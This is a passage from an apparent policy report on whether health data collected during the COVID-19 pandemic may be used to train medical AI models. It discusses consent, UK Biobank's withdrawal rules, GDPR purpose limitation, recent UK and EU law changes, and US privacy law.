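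That protection weakens once a forecasting model is used to help patients, because doctors outside the research environment must be able to query the model, or it must be moved out of that environment. Controls on each answer can still prevent extraction, but they do not stop the errors that Knolle and colleagues found, which arise when a model is used as intended.

### Why developers want more records

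Demand for national records persists mainly because larger datasets make better health models. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes three models called Comet, trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million American patients in the Epic Cosmos records. Like Foresight, the models forecast a patient's next events. The larger models did better across 78 tasks, including diagnosis and predicting the course of a disease. The largest, with a billion weights, generally matched or beat models the team had built for each task. It did worse at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

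Part of the benefit of larger collections of records comes from rare conditions. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 appears about ten times in the records of a million patients and about 570 times in the records of England's 57 million. No hospital could gather enough cases alone. Variety also helps. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combined the records of more than 3 million people in Taiwan's national health insurance database with those of 2 million Americans. When data was limited, adding records from the other country improved the model more than repeating records from the same country.

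Pooling data does not always help much. When Burkhart and colleagues combined the intensive care records of their three health systems, the average score rose only from 0.810 to 0.816. A hospital with about 3,000 or more training cases of its own could do nearly as well without pooling. Their tasks concerned events during a single hospital stay, such as low blood pressure, which are common enough for one hospital to learn from. The case for a national dataset is stronger for rare diseases and for illnesses that develop over decades.

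A model trained on more patients should memorise less about each one, but developers usually enlarge the model along with the data. At an estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, the largest Comet model can memorise about 30 bits per patient, twice as much as Foresight.

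## Consent to uses that did not yet exist

The obvious way for developers to get more health records fairly is to ask the people concerned. During the pandemic, organizations often collected data without asking for consent. The people they did ask agreed to help fight a virus, and few of them could have imagined a model like Foresight.

### Who could have agreed

Consent was possible only when people were free to refuse the collection of their data. At many venues, Western Australians who refused to register risked prison, and the law obliged Anna Reid's GP practice to send her records to GDPPR. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is also unreliable where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there often is between a person and a public authority.

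Other people could refuse, but they had to give something up. A traveller who needed a negative test to board a flight could freely agree to research on her DNA only if the testing company asked separately and sold her the test either way, and Cignpost did not ask separately.

Volunteers who sent in recordings of their coughs had a real choice. Some were probably frightened. Fear weakens consent less than a legal duty does, but it is a reason to read their agreement narrowly, because they had the virus in mind.

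| Data | Why people gave it | Consent possible at the time | Consent possible later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWA check-ins | Legal duty | None | In principle, but a 2021 law bars most reuse |
| GDPPR | Legal duty on GP practices | None, only an opt-out | Yes, because NHS England holds names and addresses |
| Airport swabs | Condition of travel | Yes, if separate from the test | Yes, through booking details |
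| UK cough recordings | Volunteered | Any kind | No, because the team replaced the barcodes |
| UK Biobank records | Volunteered before the pandemic | Any kind | Yes, because the study stays in touch |

A collector who wants to ask people for consent again has to keep the link between them and their data, which makes a leak more harmful.

### What each kind of consent would require

Specific consent covers one described study. Before training, a developer would have to tell Reid what the model is for, who will run it and whether outsiders can have the weights. This is feasible for a model built to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, but much harder for a general one. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Developers train a seizure detector on brain recordings that experts have marked as showing a seizure or not. They train a foundation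 model, a general model that others adapt later, on unmarked recordings, as with OPERA. One company is testing a brain foundation model in intensive care, and another has put such models into consumer headbands. Some of the datasets come from clinical research done decades ago, when researchers could not have told patients about the headbands.

A consent form can still limit a model whose uses are unknown. *OpenMHC* (2026) is a collection of data from wearable devices. Its agreement allows researchers to train generative models, which produce new data resembling their training data, only if nobody can recover or recreate the original data from the models. If Reid withdrew a specific consent, the developer would have to stop training on her record, but would keep the finished model unless the form provided otherwise.

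Broad consent is a single agreement to an area of future research, with a committee checking each project. According to *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobank rules, it is the international default for research biobanks. The United States revised its rules in 2018 to allow it for federally supported research. *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* notes two objections: that convenience does not justify a weaker standard, and that people's values change. Before training, the committee would have to decide whether the model falls within the area Reid agreed to, though she might dislike a model that does. She can withdraw from everything at once, but only if she finds out about a project she dislikes.

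With dynamic consent, Reid would have an online account, get a question about each new kind of use and could change her answers later. The developer would need her reply before training, and a rule for people who never reply. A changed answer would take effect at the next training run, so if she withdrew consent, a model retrained every year would exclude her data within a year. A 2025 review summarised in *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* found that such systems keep people more engaged, but exclude people without good internet access and tire others with requests. Few such systems have gone beyond pilots.

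Under an opt-out, the holder uses a person's data unless they object. The GDPR does not count silence as consent, so an opt-out needs some other legal basis. A fair opt-out would also need a notice that mentions training, and enough time to object before anyone assembles the training set, because objecting after training affects only later datasets. England's two opt-outs govern the sharing of records and give patients no separate choice about AI.

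A representative, whom England's 2026 Directions call a consultee, can speak for someone who lacks the mental capacity to decide. A daughter acting as consultee may know that her father wanted to help cure dementia, but she is much less likely to know what he would have thought of a commercial model trained on his records. If she changed her mind, the study could stop using his records in future, with the same limits as when any other participant withdraws.

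AI models can sometimes be trained on health records without patients' consent. *Generative Foundation Model for Structured and Unstructured Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a model trained on an American hospital database. The ethics boards of the two institutions responsible for the database waived the consent requirement because the records were de-identified.

### What UK Biobank's volunteers signed

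Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers aged 40 to 69. Suppose, as before, that Reid joined in 2008. She agreed on a touchscreen to the terms in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006), which gave permission for access to her medical records and for their long-term storage and use "for health-related research purposes", even after her incapacity or death. UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010) shows that volunteers could not choose which types of research to allow, and that researchers could include those in companies "looking for new treatments".

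NHS England's 2025 audit found the consent processes at UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England satisfactory. Gray reports that NHS England's Advisory Group for Data also found the consents and the materials given to participants appropriate, and that a new group then checked the results and was satisfied too. The new group consisted of the National Data Guardian and representatives of the BMA, the RCGP, the Health Research Authority and the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on the use of patient information without consent.

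The reviewers seem right that participants had explicitly agreed to share GP records for health research, which was the point that mattered for the Directions. The form asks in plain words for access to medical records. Doctors had raised doubts before. According to UK Biobank (2020), a user group for EMIS, a supplier of GP software, questioned the consent in 2017. The group was satisfied with UK Biobank's answers but still thought that each practice should opt in before releasing records. Gray gives the reviewers' conclusions but not their reasoning, so it is unclear whether any of them considered the use of the records to train a model.

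There is a fairly strong case that the consent form covers generative models. The volunteers agreed to a purpose, health research, rather than to particular methods. Delphi-2M, a generative model that forecasts disease, serves that purpose because doctors could use it to decide whom to screen. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats AI as a reasonable and inevitable way to do research.

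In *Consent and its discontents*, the philosopher Gulzaar Barn (2025) argues that people consent to a use only as it was described to them, though the paper does not discuss generative models as such. UK Biobank's leaflets described commercial research in terms of new treatments, but it later gave data to insurance companies, DNA ancestry firms and researchers whose work led to the genetic screening of embryos. News of the insurers' access caused a public outcry. UK Biobank replied that more accurate assessment of disease risk is health-related and in the public interest. Barn thinks this reply misses the point, because a volunteer who had read about treatments would not have expected insurers to use the data.

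This objection applies more to how people use a model than to training it. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, the paper on Delphi-2M, suggests that forecasts could inform healthcare providers, insurers and policymakers, mainly by adding up predictions for whole groups. Forecasting the need for hospital beds in Leeds plainly fits the spirit of the consent form, but setting insurance premiums with the same model is not obviously health research, even though the training was identical.

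UK Biobank's AI rules partly deal with this by restricting who can have a trained model. Researchers may share one unless it can reveal participants' data, generate individual records, "actual or synthetic", or otherwise substitute for the data. They must decide themselves whether their model can do any of these things. They must also return the weights to UK Biobank, which can pass them to other approved researchers.

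Delphi-2M appears to fall under the ban on sharing because it can generate complete synthetic medical histories. The team trained a second model only on those histories, and it scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, only 0.03 below the original. The synthetic histories were no closer to the training records than to those of people outside the training set, which suggests that they did not expose any particular person. The ban therefore goes beyond privacy, because it also stops researchers from passing on a substitute for data that others have to apply for.

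*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) describes a model trained partly on UK Biobank scans. Its developers plan to publish the weights for anyone to download. They rely on the consent that the original studies obtained, and state that they followed UK Biobank's access conditions. The rules allow them to publish the weights if the model cannot reproduce scans. Participants agreed to share their data with approved researchers, but once the weights are published, people without approval could use what the model learned from that data.

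The research database UK LLC is stricter than UK Biobank and never lets an AI model leave its secure environment (UK LLC, 2026). A team that wants to add AI to an approved project needs ethical approval for a novel or contentious method, and ultimately a new application. These rules protect participants' expectations better, but they also keep useful models away from hospitals.

### Leaving after the model exists

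UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. A participant can end contact only, end both contact and access to new health records, or end all use of her data. If she chooses the last, UK Biobank promises in the leaflet that information about her will not contribute "to further analyses", but warns that it cannot remove the information from analyses already done.

The distinction between finished and further analyses suits a journal article, which does not change after publication. It does not fit a trained model, because every forecast the model makes after a participant withdraws still depends partly on her record. If the model counts as a finished analysis, her withdrawal does not affect it. If each forecast counts as a further analysis, someone has to retrain the model without her record or stop using it. UK Biobank's AI rules do not settle which reading applies.

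UK Biobank has tightened its rules for data files. According to its *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP*, the company that runs its research platform was to start enforcing withdrawals on 1 April 2026. Researchers would lose access to any file that includes someone who has left until they updated it. There is no equivalent step for model weights. Copies outside the platform are another weak point. NHS England audited UK Biobank's data sharing in March 2025 and found that researchers did not have to show how or where they had destroyed their copies, but it rated the overall risk as low.

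Other studies offer participants less. At Our Future Health, even full withdrawal does not affect research that has already started, or datasets prepared before the participant left. If a dataset was prepared the day before Reid withdrew, a developer could therefore begin training on it the day after. For GP records shared under the 2026 Directions, NHS England tells participants who change their minds to contact the study, which then arranges for the sharing to stop.

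Withdrawal is even harder for people who have lost capacity. UK Biobank's volunteers are now between about 56 and 89, and Barn points out that many will decline while the study keeps its right to use their data. The leaflet says someone else can fill in the withdrawal form for a participant who is ill, but it does not say clearly whether that person can also decide to withdraw them.

Unlearning is unreliable, so a study should not promise to remove people from finished models. It could promise to leave them out of every version trained after they withdraw, and to retire older versions by a stated date. To keep that promise, it could maintain an up-to-date list of participants and budget for retraining.

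### What participants say

The most relevant study of UK Biobank's volunteers concerned tissue samples. UK Biobank wanted samples that hospitals had kept after biopsies, and asked the regulator, the Human Tissue Authority, whether volunteers' existing consent covered them. About half of the volunteers surveyed had not realised that their medical records might include tissue. The regulator replied that the samples might need fresh consent, because people should not be surprised by how researchers use what they gave.

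In *The research relationship*, Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025) then put the question to 94 participants in 12 focus groups. They supported access to the samples and did not want to be asked again. They had joined to be useful, and they thought UK Biobank was better placed than they were to judge research. One feared that with repeated requests "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK". Thompson and colleagues conclude that consent begins a relationship that the study has to maintain through good communication and oversight.

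These findings matter because they separate surprise at a use from objection to it. But the groups were friendly to UK Biobank. The researchers were working for its own ethics committee, 90 of the 94 participants were white, and people who give up 90 minutes to discuss a study probably like it. One participant explained their trust by saying "there hasn't been any scandal about Biobank that I've noticed". The groups met between November 2022 and August 2023, well before participants' records appeared for sale. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reported that in March 2026 a journalist found a volunteer's hospital diagnoses in exposed data, using the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The volunteer had helped the journalist, but the leaflet had promised that nobody could trace data back to participants.

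Biobank donors often do not remember what they agreed to. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, a survey at a Canadian hospital, 78% of donors felt the consent discussion had given them enough understanding. Only 20% recalled hearing that drug companies might use their samples for profit, and 10% remembered no discussion at all. The survey can't show whether staff left things out or donors forgot them. Either way, donors' satisfaction with the consent process is poor evidence that they know what they agreed to.

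Attitudes also depend on who uses the data and what kind of data it is. Barn reports that when UK Biobank consulted the public on its rules before recruitment, some respondents worried about insurers and market research. In South Korea, *Conditional trust as a driver of public engagement in Korea's national project* found people fairly relaxed about sharing personal data with a delivery company but more cautious about medical or research uses of their biological data.

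Researchers may misjudge what donors want. In *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, a Nigerian study, 12 of 30 biomedical researchers found blanket consent, which has no limits, acceptable, and nine preferred broad consent. One researcher thought that most donors forget about their samples and get on with their lives, but this is an impression, and researchers benefit if it is true.

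None of these studies tested whether people would let their records train an AI model, so the support they found cannot be assumed to extend to training. A useful experiment would describe the same disease-forecasting model to different groups, changing only who owns it, what it is for and whether anyone can download the weights. If Barn is right, support should fall sharply when the owner is an insurer instead of the NHS.

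### What asking costs

People who agree to take part in research differ from people who do not. UK Biobank's volunteers are whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and Delphi-2M, a model trained on their data, reproduced patterns specific to them. The study could recruit only living people, so its data contains no deaths before recruitment, which distorts the model's estimates of mortality. A model trained on volunteers may therefore work worst for the people who are least likely to volunteer, including many who would have agreed if anyone had contacted them.

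Bias from relying on volunteers varies in size. The Delphi-2M model's average score fell only from 0.69 to 0.67 when its developers tested it on Danish registry data, which covers people who had not volunteered. Some of the model's biases were unrelated to consent. It predicted diseases recorded only in hospitals about ten times as often for people who already had other hospital records, partly because not every source of records was available for every participant. Developers can measure such biases and correct some of them. Compulsory collection also has gaps, since GDPPR omits everyone with a Type 1 objection.

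Asking half a million people for consent again would also take money from research, and some would drop out because of the inconvenience, not because they objected. The Korean study suggests a compromise of asking again only for major changes, highly sensitive data or commercial uses. Publishing the weights of a model trained on participants' records would be a reasonable case for asking again, while analysing the same records with a new statistical method would not.

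The strongest objection to strict consent is that it would have blocked research whose value nobody could have foreseen. UK Biobank describes a study of about 400 participants who had brain scans before and after catching COVID-19, which found that even mild infections change the brain. Nobody could have asked for specific consent to it before the disease existed. Sudlow's argument that delay leads to deaths also applies here. The best reply is that broad consent already covered this study, and that a participant would easily recognise it as health research. The example does not justify using the same consent for insurance.

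### Letting law and public debate decide

Some scholars want to rely less on consent. Hanley and colleagues propose treating brain data as something to look after collectively rather than as property that each person licenses. Thompson and colleagues want institutions to earn trust instead of perfecting their consent forms.

The argument is strongest for compelled data. Reid never consented to GDPPR, so there is no agreement to interpret. Parliament gave ministers the power to take her records, and it could debate whether anyone may train a model on them. A public panel could also consider people whom no consent form protects. Barn notes that a volunteer's DNA reveals information about relatives who never agreed. Similarly, doctors may use a model trained on volunteers' data to decide whether patients who never volunteered get treatment.

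The main weakness of this view is that institutions change. UK Biobank had an independent Ethics and Governance Council, but has replaced it with a committee of its own board. People involved with the study have called its access process "relatively permissive". A majority may also accept uses that a minority has good reason to fear, as happened to asylum seekers with Eurodac. There is therefore still a case for an individual right to refuse after a vote in Parliament, and Reid should be able to keep her records out of a training set even if most patients are happy to share theirs.

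## Applying purpose limitation to AI training

Anna Reid never consented to GDPPR. Under the GDPR and the UK GDPR, whether a developer may train a model on her record therefore depends largely on whether training is compatible with the purpose for which the health service collected it.

### The rule and its exception for research

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR bans incompatible uses of personal data, but reuse for scientific or historical research, statistics or public-interest archives does not count as incompatible if the controller follows Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all that researchers use no more personal data than they need. They should use coded records if the study allows it, and anonymous data if that would be enough. The preamble defines research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work, so a company that trains a medical model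 has some claim to the exception.

The exception covers only whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose. A researcher also needs a legal basis and, for health data, a further justification such as a national law on research.

For any other new purpose, the controller has to get consent, rely on a law that authorises the change, or carry out the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The test has five factors:

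- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive, as health data is;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The article does not weight the factors or set a threshold for passing. The controller, which usually wants the new use, carries out the test itself, and nobody checks the result unless a regulator investigates.

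### Check-in records and a model of movement

Suppose a European city made people check in at cafés and theatres in 2021, and its health department still has the names, venues and times for 400,000 of them. The transport department wants to use these records to train a model that predicts how busy each district will be each hour, so that it can plan bus services.

The two purposes have little in common. Contact tracers identify the few people who sat near an infected person, while the model would make predictions about everyone. A model that predicts where infections will spread would be much closer to the original purpose. The context also counts against the transport department, because people had to check in and the city told them that only contact tracers would use the records.

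Weekly check-ins at a mosque or a clinic can reveal someone's religion or illness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveals such facts counts as sensitive. Removing the names would not help much. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million.

The consequences depend on who uses the model. Using its forecasts to improve bus timetables would harm nobody, but police could use the same forecasts to send more patrols to some districts than others.

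The outcome depends on the safeguards. The model needs only the number of people in each district at each hour, so the health department could calculate those totals, drop the very small ones and share only the rest. EU regulators have accepted since 2014 that reliably anonymising data is compatible with the purpose of collecting it. Training on individual trails should therefore fail the compatibility test, which training on the totals does not need to pass. Totals would be useless for a model that predicts where a particular person will go, but such a model would do badly on all five factors.

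The city should probably not have had the records at all by then. England, for example, told venues to delete theirs after 21 days.

### GP records and a model of heart attacks

Now suppose NHS England trains a model on GDPPR to predict who will have a heart attack in the next ten years, and GPs use it to decide which patients to offer preventive drugs.

Both purposes protect patients' health, and COVID-19 raises the risk of a heart attack for some time after infection. A heart attack model limited to recently infected patients would therefore be closely linked to the original purpose. For other patients, the only link is that both purposes concern health, which is true of almost anything a health service does.

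The context in which the data were collected is less favourable to reuse for AI training. Patients speak to their GPs in confidence, practices had to supply the records, and NHS England's contracts required research on those records to relate to COVID-19.

The data is highly sensitive, and its completeness makes it easier to identify people. medConfidential made this point in 2026 by quoting the Goldacre Review, a study of health data for the English health department. If someone knows three facts about a person and finds a single matching record in a sample of 5% of the population, that record is only 5% likely to be the person's, because 19 other matches may lie outside the sample. In a dataset of the whole population, a single match is certain to be the right one. GDPPR omits patients with a Type 1 objection, so a single match there is slightly less than certain.

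The consequences count in favour of the model. Reid might start taking a statin years earlier, as might patients whose records were never in the training set. The risks are the altered predictions that Knolle and colleagues found for returning patients, and the possibility that an insurer obtains the model. The safeguards would be good during training but weaker once GPs started querying the model.

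A controller could defend either answer. The explicit COVID-19 limit should probably decide the question against the model, because the context of collection would matter little if a written exclusion did not weigh heavily against the uses it excluded. NHS England could still ask ministers for a new Direction.

If a university team trains the same model to find out how well heart attacks can be predicted, the five factors don't apply, because the law treats research as compatible with the original purpose. This holds even if the records, training and weights are identical. The research treatment ends when GPs start using the model on patients, because that is care. Under British law, the research rules also don't cover work done to make decisions about particular people, unless it is approved medical research.

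The GDPR's purpose rule would therefore not have stopped the Foresight team from training a general forecaster of disease.

### When a model is anonymous, and what later users must check

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave its main advice on AI models in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) addresses two questions that determine how far purpose limitation reaches after training: whether the law still covers the model, and what happens if the training was unlawful. It leaves aside the Article 6(4) test, noting only that the test may be relevant and that national regulators should assess whether it applies.

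In the EDPB's view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set and that ordinary queries would produce such data, even by accident. Regulators should consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they need evidence beyond the developer's word. Some models, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

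The language model that reproduced 901 names from Yale's hospital records is clearly not anonymous by this standard. Foresight is harder to classify. It probably retains very little about most patients, but its developers have published no extraction tests, so regulators would have to treat whether it is anonymous as an open question.

If the training was unlawful, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it. Suppose a developer trained a model on the UK Biobank files that leaked onto GitHub, and the weights contain details of some participants. If the same developer runs the model, a regulator can act against the training and therefore against the model's later use. The regulator's powers range from fining the developer to ordering it to delete the dataset or even the model.

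A hospital that buys the model must be able to show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB expects it to check where the data came from, including whether it came from a data breach and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. If the hospital relies on its legitimate interests, meaning a benefit that outweighs the harm to the people concerned, it must also treat the unlawful training as a factor against its use.

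If a developer trains a model unlawfully but makes it truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not affect later users. The regulator can still punish the developer for the training.

This gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation, which protects the people in the training set. But it also means a developer can break a promise of limited use and pass on a model that others may use for any purpose under data protection law. The EDPB's analysis covers only training that had no valid legal basis, and does not separately consider training for an incompatible purpose. The two usually coincide, because the GDPR's preamble excuses a controller from finding a new legal basis only when the new purpose is compatible.

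### British law since February 2026

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British rules on reuse, and most of the changes took effect on 5 February 2026, five days before the new Directions on GDPPR. The Act keeps the five factors but adds a list of purposes that always count as compatible, so the controller does not need to weigh the factors for them. The list includes responding to an emergency, investigating crime, protecting vulnerable people, collecting tax and meeting a legal obligation. Ministers can add to it through regulations approved by Parliament.

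The Act uses the definition of an emergency in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which covers events that threaten serious harm to human welfare, including illness. In another pandemic, a phone company could therefore reuse its customers' location records to help the response without a compatibility test. Responding to an emergency also counts as a "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal basis that lets organisations use data without weighing their interests against those of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot rely on this basis for their official tasks.

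These provisions make it easier to bring data into an emergency response but don't cover reusing it afterwards. Anyone who wanted to reuse the phone company's records after the pandemic would need another legal route. The Act gives the police one, since crime is on the same list.

Research already counted as compatible with the original purpose, but the Act now defines research broadly. Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the definition as covering "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. The Act is stricter about data collected on the basis of consent, which usually requires fresh consent for reuse, and research is not among the exceptions. This affects fewer medical studies than it may seem, because British universities and the NHS normally rely on their public tasks as the legal basis, even when they ask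 participants to sign a consent form.

Bevan Brittan also reports a Court of Appeal ruling in a case about a cyber attack on the retailer DSG. The court held that data is personal if the controller can identify people from it, even if an attacker could not. The ruling strengthens the case that GDPPR records are personal data in NHS England's hands, because NHS England also collects the names.

The law may change again. On 15 July 2026 the UK government, then led by Keir Starmer, asked for evidence on how data rules affect AI, with a deadline of 9 September. *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) lists purpose limitation among the rules that organisations had already reported as difficult, and leaves open whether the answer is more guidance, small changes or "more fundamental reform". The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *Regulatory Outlook*, considers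 it unclear whether Andy Burnham's new government will pursue the call for evidence.

In its reply, medConfidential asked for a full list of how each controller has used a person's data, with a button to switch off the optional uses, which is a more modest request than a new principle. The ICO has promised new guidance on purpose limitation. The technology trade body techUK reports in *ICO publishes update to government on economic growth commitments* (2026) that the regulator is also working with ministers on a statutory code for AI.

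### Changes under way in the European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The GDPR amendments are not yet law. EU leaders wanted to finish the whole package by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), but the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position only on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, netzpolitik.org, 2026).

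The proposed change most relevant to pandemic data concerns research. The Commission wanted reuse for research to count as compatible regardless of the Article 6(4) test. Drafts from the Council of the EU (2026) kept this, and according to a note from its presidency, research would need no "additional compatibility test". This would mostly settle a doubt about the current wording, which already treats research as not incompatible. The definition of research matters more. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines it in its binding provisions, so a definition in the GDPR could shape other laws too.

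EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, fears that a broad definition of research would let companies develop and tune commercial AI under rules meant for public-interest science. The EU's data protection authorities support having a definition and, according to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, want it to require a systematic method, independence and verifiable results. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, also prefers to define research by its methods rather than by its expected contribution to innovation (*Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*). Foresight would probably qualify under either approach, but adjusting a company's chatbot to keep customers longer would not.

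The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that coded records might fall outside the GDPR for a holder who cannot trace them to anyone. Under that definition, the Foresight researchers, who saw only coded records, could have argued that purpose limitation did not apply to them. Member states rejected the change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that their position keeps the current definition and adds standards for coding data.

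The Council would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their legitimate interests, while people keep a right to object. Rudl calls this legal basis shaky. Public authorities could not use it for their official tasks, so it would help makers of learning apps more than it would help a health service. Even with this legal basis, a company that collected the data for another purpose would still have to show that training is compatible with the original purpose.

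Article 10(2)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to have data practices that cover where the training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. This duty was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses but has been delayed. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) describes the delay, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* page (2026) records Parliament's approval of the amendments in June. The duty will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

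Article 10(2)(b) does not itself prohibit any use of data. If a developer records "collected for contact tracing, used to predict loan defaults", the record does not make the reuse lawful, though a regulator could use it as evidence. Developers of high-risk systems must also declare that they comply with EU data protection law, but the EDPB does not regard that declaration as proof of compliance.

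The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on sharing health records, will have a larger effect. From March 2029, hospitals and other holders must make most kinds of health data available to applicants who obtain a permit from a public body. The regulation lists the permitted purposes, which include public health, statistics, teaching and health research. Research expressly includes training and testing algorithms for medical devices and other AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data to set insurance terms, to advertise or to make decisions that harm the people concerned. Applicants must work in a secure environment and may take only anonymous results out of it. Patients can opt out.

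For a European counterpart of GDPPR, the original COVID-19 purpose would then hardly matter. A team could get a permit to train a heart attack model because the regulation authorises that purpose. Patients would lose the protection of the original promise to use their data for COVID-19, but the regulation would limit uses to a fixed list, require an outside body to decide on each application, and ban the uses patients are most likely to fear.

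### The United States

The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation. The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest, but it covers only federal agencies and only records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency looks up by name or number. An agency normally needs a person's written consent to disclose such a record. One exception is a "routine use", which the Act defines as a use compatible with the purpose of collection. The agency announces routine uses in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and allows 30 days for comments.

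Courts disagree about what "compatible" means here. In 1989 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia required the reason for disclosing a record to overlap meaningfully with the reason for collecting it. Four years later the appeals court in Washington, DC, held that a disclosure is compatible unless it would actually frustrate the original purpose. Training a heart attack model on federal COVID-19 records would easily pass the second test but might fail the first.

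The health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, apply to health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and their contractors. Research on identifiable records normally needs the patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board. But a hospital that removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates except years, may use or sell the remaining data for any purpose, including AI training. Under the GDPR, many of these records would still count as personal data.

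Everywhere else, much depends on what a company promised. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had rented out customers' details after promising not to share them, and had changed its privacy policy to cover data it had already collected. A company that makes no promise is less likely to face FTC action. More than a dozen states now require companies to keep to the purposes they disclosed or obtain consent, but these laws usually exempt government bodies and records covered by HIPAA.

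### Attaching the purpose to the model

Under European law, purpose limitation mostly stops applying once a model is anonymous. In *Regulating AI with Purpose Limitation for Models* (2024), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier proposed applying it to trained models as well as data. A developer would have to state a model's purpose, and nobody could use the model or pass it on for anything else, whether or not its weights contain personal data. They argue that the harm from reusing a model often falls on people whose data was never in the training set. For instance, an insurer or employer could use a model trained on data from volunteers in a psychiatric study to judge applicants who know nothing about the study.

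The proposal suits Foresight well in one respect, because it limits how people use the model, and anyone can tell a forecast about recently infected patients from a heart attack score for the whole population. NHS England could have approved the model for studying the pandemic's effects, and that limit would have applied to any hospital or company that later received the weights, whereas a contract binds only those who sign it.

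It suits Foresight less well in another respect, because NHS England's advisers already disagreed about which studies counted as COVID-19 research and would face the same arguments about each use of a model. The purpose would need narrower wording, and someone other than the developer would have to interpret it.

A more basic objection is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Biega and Finck quote Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, and the lawyer Yann Padova, who wrote in 2015 that innovation requires processing data "without a pre-determined purpose". A chatbot's developer could state its purpose as "assistance", which would exclude nothing, or list thousands of uses and still miss most of what people ask it to do.

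The AI Act offers a partial answer, since it already ties duties to a system's intended purpose. A company that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of its developer. Lawmakers could similarly attach conditions to uses without defining everything a model is for. That would regulate how a chatbot is used, but it would not keep a promise made to people whose records helped train it. A simpler rule for those records would bar general-purpose models from training on data that people had to hand over for one stated purpose. Such models would lose little, because they can learn medicine from textbooks and journals.

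Strict limits on models would also prevent some beneficial uses. OPERA grew out of recordings made to detect COVID-19, and a model bound to that purpose could not have been used to recognise chronic lung disease, a use most of the volunteers would probably have welcomed. Workable limits would therefore need a way to change a model's purpose openly, perhaps by applying the five factors to the new use and publishing the result. Enforcement would remain uneven, because a regulator could stop a hospital or an insurer from using a model for the wrong purpose but could do little about someone who downloaded the weights and ran the model at home.

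### Which pandemic reuses the laws would stop

The table applies the laws in force in December 2026 to reuses of pandemic data, and covers how US federal law would treat the same conduct.

| Reuse | EU or UK law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Police requests for check-in records | Allowed where police have a general power and no special statute forbids it | The same |
| Tested.me's marketing emails | Stopped | Stopped only if the firm had broken a promise |
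| Research on DNA from airport swabs | Stopped without separate, explicit consent | Largely allowed if the terms disclosed it |
| Face recognition trained on masked selfies | Stopped in most cases without explicit consent | Allowed, though Illinois requires consent |
| GDPPR records for studies that patients joined | Allowed | Allowed with the patient's authorisation |
| GDPPR records to train a general disease forecaster | Allowed as research by the GDPR, but stopped by the COVID-19 Directions | Allowed once the hospital removes the listed identifiers |
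| OPERA's training on coughs | Allowed as research | Allowed unless it broke a promise |

In these cases, purpose limitation works best against companies that wanted to sell something. It does much less against governments, which can change the law or use an existing power that overrides the original purpose. British law has moved further in that direction, because police who asked for check-in records today could point to a list of compatible purposes that includes tackling crime.

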